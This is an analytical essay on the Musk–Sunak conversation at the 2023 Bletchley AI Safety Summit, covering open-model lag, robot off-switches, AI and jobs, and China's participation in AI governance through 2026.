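Sunak also asked about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Some people at the summit feared that criminals would use them, while others considered them essential to innovation. Musk replied that open models lagged behind closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and that with AI improving at least fivefold a year, this was a big difference.

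If capability grows by a factor of *g* each year, a model that is *m* months behind is worse by a factor of *g*^(*m*/12). With *g* = 5, a 12-month lag makes it 5 times worse and a 6-month lag makes it √5, or about 2.2, times worse. Musk also said that growth might be tenfold, in which case the same lags would make it 10 and about 3.2 times worse.

Musk never said what his "five times" measured, and 2026 results show how much the choice of measure matters. On a coding test run by Amazon, its open, downloadable model Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). The closed model therefore passed 1.3 times as many tasks as the open one, which failed 2.3 times as many. Musk's estimate of the lag has held up better than his multiple, as the best open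 models in late 2026 were still some months behind the best closed ones.

The months of lag probably matter more for safety than the multiple. They give governments and companies time to discover what a new generation of closed models can do before anyone can download something similar. That may be why Musk thought it "might be an OK situation". But the lag only postpones the problem. Musk expected open models to approach human-level intelligence and perhaps pass it, and he said, "I don't quite know what to do about it."

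Musk still leaned slightly towards open source because he thought people could at least see what was going on. He then weakened his own argument by describing a model as a "gigantic file of inscrutable numbers". Outsiders can test an open model thoroughly, but they cannot read it line by line as they would ordinary software.

### Robots with an off-switch

Musk was more specific about humanoid robots, which Tesla was developing. He said a person can escape from a car by running up a flight of stairs, but a humanoid robot could follow, and a software update might one day make it unfriendly. He wanted each robot to have a "hardwired local cut-off," perhaps triggered by a spoken keyword, that nobody could change over the internet.

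A physical off switch is sound engineering, because anyone who can send a robot a malicious update can also disable a switch that exists only in software. The physical switch would help against a hacked or faulty robot if somebody was close enough to use it, but it would not help against AI systems without bodies, which most of the summit was about.

### "No job is needed"

Musk made headlines with his answer when Sunak raised AI's effect on jobs, the subject people asked the prime minister about most. Musk called AI "the most disruptive force in history" and said that "there will come a point where no job is needed". He said people could still work for personal satisfaction, but AI would be able to do everything. He predicted that everyone would have a "universal high income" instead of a universal basic income, a regular state payment that covers the essentials.

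Musk conflated three claims: that AI will be able to do all work, that people will then not need jobs, and that everyone will share in the wealth. Each claim needs its own support, and he gave much more for the first than for the other two.

Musk based his prediction that AI will be able to do all work on the improvement he had seen in OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, which he expected to continue. He accepted that new technologies usually follow an S-curve, with rapid growth that later levels off, but thought AI would stay on the steep part for a long time. He gave no date in 2023, but in November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years.

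Progress since then has favoured him. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a large rise in 13 months, though the best agent still fell short on more than half of the projects. The index also covers only work that freelancers can deliver by computer, and automating jobs such as nursing and plumbing would require capable robots as well.

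Sunak doubted that jobs would disappear. He described AI as a "co-pilot" that helps people do their jobs better and said it was already creating work. He also said an MIT study had found that about 60 percent of jobs had not existed 40 years earlier. He was probably referring to research by the MIT economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that around 60 percent of American workers in 2018 held kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. That period is nearly 80 years, about twice as long as Sunak suggested.

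The historical argument also depends on what AI will be able to do. New jobs appeared in the past because machines replaced some human abilities and left people better at others. If Musk is right that AI will do everything, it will do the new jobs too. Sunak's main remedy, a "world-class" education system with retraining at any age, likewise works only while people can do something better or more cheaply than AI. Data Center Dynamics questioned the idea of AI as a co-pilot. Sunak had said that day that AI could let a benefits caseworker do a week's work in an hour, and the site asked why the department would not then cut its staff by a factor of thirty.

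So far, employers have not cut jobs on anything like that scale. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

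These studies cannot refute a forecast about machines that do not exist yet, but they show why the second claim does not follow from the first. If no employer will hire a graduate because AI is cheaper, the graduate still has to pay rent. "No job is needed" can mean that the economy no longer needs workers or that people no longer need wages, and the former could happen long before the latter.

Whether people could live without wages depends on how the gains from AI are shared, and Musk said very little about that. He said AI would be a "leveller" because everyone would have access to the genie. Cheap AI may well make many goods and services cheap, so a modest income would buy a great deal. But access to a chatbot doesn't give people ownership of data centres, factories or land, and anyone without a wage would need a share in those, a payment from the state, or free goods. Musk did not say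 which he had in mind or who would pay for it. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the Iain Banks novels he recommended as the best picture of an AI future also skip the transition from capitalism to abundance. The New Statesman noted that Sunak never asked where the energy and materials would come from.

Sunak did object on one point, saying "I'm someone who believes work gives you meaning" and asking where people would find drive and purpose without it. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) reported that Musk had himself named meaning as one of the challenges of the future, and joked that when working at 3am he sometimes wondered why he didn't just wait for the AI to do it. More seriously, he replied that many jobs are dangerous or tedious and nobody would miss them, and that people still enjoy competing in the Olympics although machines are faster.

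The comparison with sport shows that people can value doing something that a machine does better. Millions of amateurs run or play chess with no hope of winning anything. But they do it by choice, and most have an income from something else. The comparison therefore addresses Sunak's worry about purpose better than the worry he said he heard most often from the public, which was whether they and their children would have jobs.

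## Musk's case for including China

During the Lancaster House conversation, Sunak told Musk that inviting China to the summit "was not an easy decision" and that many people had criticised him for it. Musk replied, "It's essential." Sunak then asked whether governments should engage with China at all, and added, "Can we trust them?" Without answering directly, Musk said AI safety was a "moot situation" if China was not on board, and thanked Sunak for the invitation and China for accepting it. *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak chat China, killer robots* (Smout, 2023) quotes him as saying, "If they're not participants, it's pointless." He wanted the United States, Britain and China to be "aligned on safety" because they led the field.

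### The argument

Musk said the "single biggest objection" he hears to any AI rules is that China will ignore them and "jump into the lead". He then said that China was willing to take part in AI safety, which, if true, would remove that objection.

This extends Musk's 2017 argument, that a company that holds back alone will fall behind, from companies to countries. But in 2017 he could point to a regulator with power over every American company. No regulator has power over both the United States and China, so his argument depends on each government keeping its word or on some way of checking that it does. Musk proposed no way of checking, so he needed an answer to Sunak's question about trust.

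A country can take part by attending a meeting, signing a statement or accepting limits that require it to give something up. People who worry about China taking the lead doubt that it will accept such limits, and in November 2023 Musk could point only to attendance and a signature. The Bletchley Declaration was non-binding and let each country act on its own assessment of risk, so China could honour it without changing its behaviour. The signature was still useful because it put the Chinese government on record as accepting that frontier AI is dangerous, which Chinese scientists and foreign diplomats could later quote back to it.

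Musk also did not need the word "pointless" to argue for including China. American and British laboratories built the leading models in 2023, and a rule that stops one of them from releasing a dangerous model protects people everywhere, whatever China does. His claim is more plausible for superintelligence, if a single careless developer anywhere could endanger everyone, though even then safer behaviour by the leading laboratories would delay the danger.

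A safety rule that delays each release would still leave American companies ahead if the delay is shorter than their lead and they keep developing while they wait. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The best Chinese models in late 2026 were some months behind the best American ones, so a 30-day wait would leave most of that lead intact. The six-month halt in training that Musk had endorsed in March 2023 might have used up all of it. The objection about China is therefore a serious argument against long pauses but a weak one against testing.

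### What Musk heard in Beijing

Musk's evidence that China was willing to take part came mainly from his visit to China. He told Sunak that AI safety had been his "main subject of discussion" with Chinese leaders that year, and that they took it seriously.

Musk visited China from 30 May to 1 June 2023. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) reconstructed his 44 hours there from Chinese government statements and social media sightings, because he posted almost nothing. The official accounts of his meetings are about subjects other than AI. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qin Gang Meets with Chief Executive Officer of Tesla Elon Musk* (2023), the foreign minister compared China's relations with America to driving a car, and Musk opposed cutting supply chains between the two countries. Zhong (2023), in *China's commerce minister meets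 Elon Musk*, reported that the commerce minister discussed trade and Tesla's growth with him. The industry minister came closest to AI, exchanging views with Musk on "intelligent connected vehicles", according to Ma (2023) in *Minister of Industry and Information Technology meets with Elon Musk*.

These accounts are short, and each ministry had reason to stress its own business, so Musk could have raised AI safety without either of them mentioning it. Reuters also reported that Musk met Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, then the Communist Party's sixth-ranking official. Neither side published anything about the meeting, which was Ding's first known one-on-one with a foreign chief executive, according to VOA. Musk may have spent much of it on AI.

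Musk consistently said that he had raised the subject, though his emphasis changed. In June he described "very productive discussions" on AI risks and said he understood that China "will be initiating AI regulation" (The Korea Times, 2023). In September he told senators at the forum that he had raised the risks of superintelligence with senior officials, according to the attendee who spoke to Edgerton. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* paraphrased him in July as saying he had spent "a good amount of time" on AI safety in China, but in his November account it was his main subject. All of these accounts come from Musk, so they do not corroborate one another.

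Musk gave his best reason for believing the Chinese in July, during an audio discussion with two members of Congress on the day he launched xAI. He had warned the Chinese that a superintelligence could take power from the Communist Party, and thought this "resonated because no government wants to find itself unseated". He concluded that China was "on Team Humanity" and "definitely interested" in an international framework. This would have been a better answer to Sunak than the one he gave, because a government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to be careful even if nobody trusts it.

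Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, disagreed in the same discussion. He feared that the warning would not slow China's AI work and that Xi Jinping would use the technology for "totalitarian control". He also questioned whether China had ever played a constructive part in global institutions, Edgerton reported. The party's fear of losing control could lead it to restrain AI or, equally, to build more AI that it controls.

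Musk's prediction about regulation soon came true. Butts reports in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’* that China's internet regulator published the country's first rules on generative AI the day after the July discussion. The regulator had released a draft in April, before Musk's visit, so he needed no inside knowledge to make the forecast. The rules apply to services offered to the public and deal largely with what chatbots may say. They disprove the idea that China would leave AI unregulated, but they have little to do with the superintelligence Musk says he discussed.

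### Tesla's business in China

Some people discount Musk's view of China because of Tesla. China was the company's second-largest market, and its Shanghai factory had made more than half of the Teslas sold worldwide in 2022, according to MIT Technology Review. Musk acknowledged the problem himself in July 2023, saying, "I have some vested interests in China but honestly, I think China is underrated" (The Washington Times, 2023). His dependence on China continued after the summit. Fortune's *Elon Musk makes surprise China visit after delaying India trip* (2024) reported that he flew to Beijing in April 2024 and met Premier Li Qiang while Tesla was seeking approval for its self-driving software.

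Because Tesla sells cars in China, Musk has good reason to praise Chinese leaders and to avoid saying on camera whether they can be trusted. His private impressions of what they believe should therefore count for little without other evidence. But his commercial interest doesn't affect whether rules work better with China included, and researchers without that interest reached a similar conclusion.

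### The dispute over the invitation

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him before the summit that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation to China and asked him to withdraw it. She argued that China used technology to oppress millions and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. Sunak answered that no strategy for AI could be serious "without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers.

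Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) acknowledged that inviting China might look contradictory. The British government had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge and had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's 5G network. But China had advanced AI and detailed rules for it, and Britain needed China's involvement if it wanted to lead on AI governance. The think tank recommended engaging China cautiously.

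Garfinkel and Heim made a more detailed case in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, drawing on a workshop at the research organisation GovAI. They thought export controls on chips would probably only delay China's ability to build dangerous models, so global governance would likely fail without China. Several participants thought the summit might be a rare chance to involve China, because the G7 and similar groups exclude it by default. A country is also more likely to accept rules it helped to write, and Chinese policy was still easy to influence. At least one participant disagreed with inviting China, because its delegates might make other countries less keen to take part, cause more disagreement and inhibit discussion of sensitive subjects, although smaller side meetings could reduce that last problem.

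This argument is better than Musk's because it does not depend on China already being willing. In this argument, the invitation was a way to make China more willing, and failure would have meant a less productive two-day meeting. Truss's objection would have been stronger if Britain had offered China technology or accepted binding limits in return for a promise. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

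### China at Bletchley Park

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who shared the stage at the opening session with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He called for cooperation but defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Henshall's (2023) *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* reports that Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this as a reference to American chip controls, which the US had tightened two weeks earlier. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the delegation also asked for a larger voice for developing countries. China signed the Declaration that day.

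Accounts of the second day conflict. Reuters first reported that the Chinese were not included in the talks. But China's technology ministry said on 3 November that Wu had attended the senior ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also places Wu in the closed meetings. Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and group photograph. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. Most likely China attended at least part of the day's talks and Britain chose not to publicise it.

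China supported the general statement but did not endorse the more practical agreement on testing models before release, and its ministry declined to explain why. The agreement said governments would work with others that had "aligned interests", so it is unclear whether China refused to join or Britain never expected it to. xAI endorsed the agreement on the same day that Musk called efforts without China pointless, so his company evidently saw some use, or at least no harm, in cooperation without China.

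### The "Sigh" cartoon

A few hours before the interview, Musk posted a cartoon on X with the word "Sigh". It showed governments at the summit voicing concern about the dangers of AI while privately wanting to build it first. Griffin (2023), in *Elon Musk mocks politicians at AI summit ahead of interview*, took it to mean that Musk doubted the attendees' motives.

That evening Musk cited China's attendance to Sunak as evidence of its willingness. If the cartoon was right, attendance and supportive statements show very little, because a government hoping to win the race would also attend and sign. The cartoon doesn't undermine Musk's hope for alignment, though, since rivals can agree on a shared danger. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out to Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons despite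 being on bad terms. Drexel doubted that the example would apply to China, because American diplomats complain that it puts its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change. He also suggested that talking about safety might simply give China time to catch up.

Musk's joke applied to companies as well. He had publicly launched xAI less than four months after the pause letter.

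### The United States and China since the summit

China signed some later summit agreements but not others. In May 2024, leaders from the same ten countries and the European Union that had endorsed testing at Bletchley signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), again without China. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did make the same safety commitments as xAI in Seoul. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused.

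China has also been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues reported that 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it by July 2026. This supports Musk's claim that China wants to take part in governing AI, but a separate body led from Shanghai falls short of the alignment he hoped for.

Direct talks between the United States and China support Musk's case more strongly. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In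 September, despite American accusations of AI theft, negotiators proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

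A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding after an accident without slowing either side's progress in AI, so agreeing to one doesn't show that either would accept a limit on what it builds. China's draft export controls of October 2026 are similarly ambiguous. They cover 23 AI technologies, and the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Beijing is evidently prepared to restrict its own companies, but export controls also keep valuable technology from competitors and do not limit development at home.

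Washington, meanwhile, has tried to keep China behind without its consent. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026). America already had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of a UN scientific panel's report.

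A lead of that size weakens the claim that safety rules are "pointless" without China, because it gives American companies room to accept some rules on their own. It may also affect China's willingness to accept rules. Drexel thought in 2023 that Chinese leaders might push for stricter international rules if they decided they could not keep pace, since such rules would slow America down. But chip controls add to the resentment that Wu expressed at Bletchley, and if Garfinkel and Heim are right, the advantage is temporary.

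Musk expected China's participation to remove the main objection to regulation elsewhere. China has since regulated its own companies and joined the talks, but the US federal government still does not require licenses for AI models, and Trump's June 2026 order expressly ruled out such a requirement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI while his officials discussed them with the Chinese.
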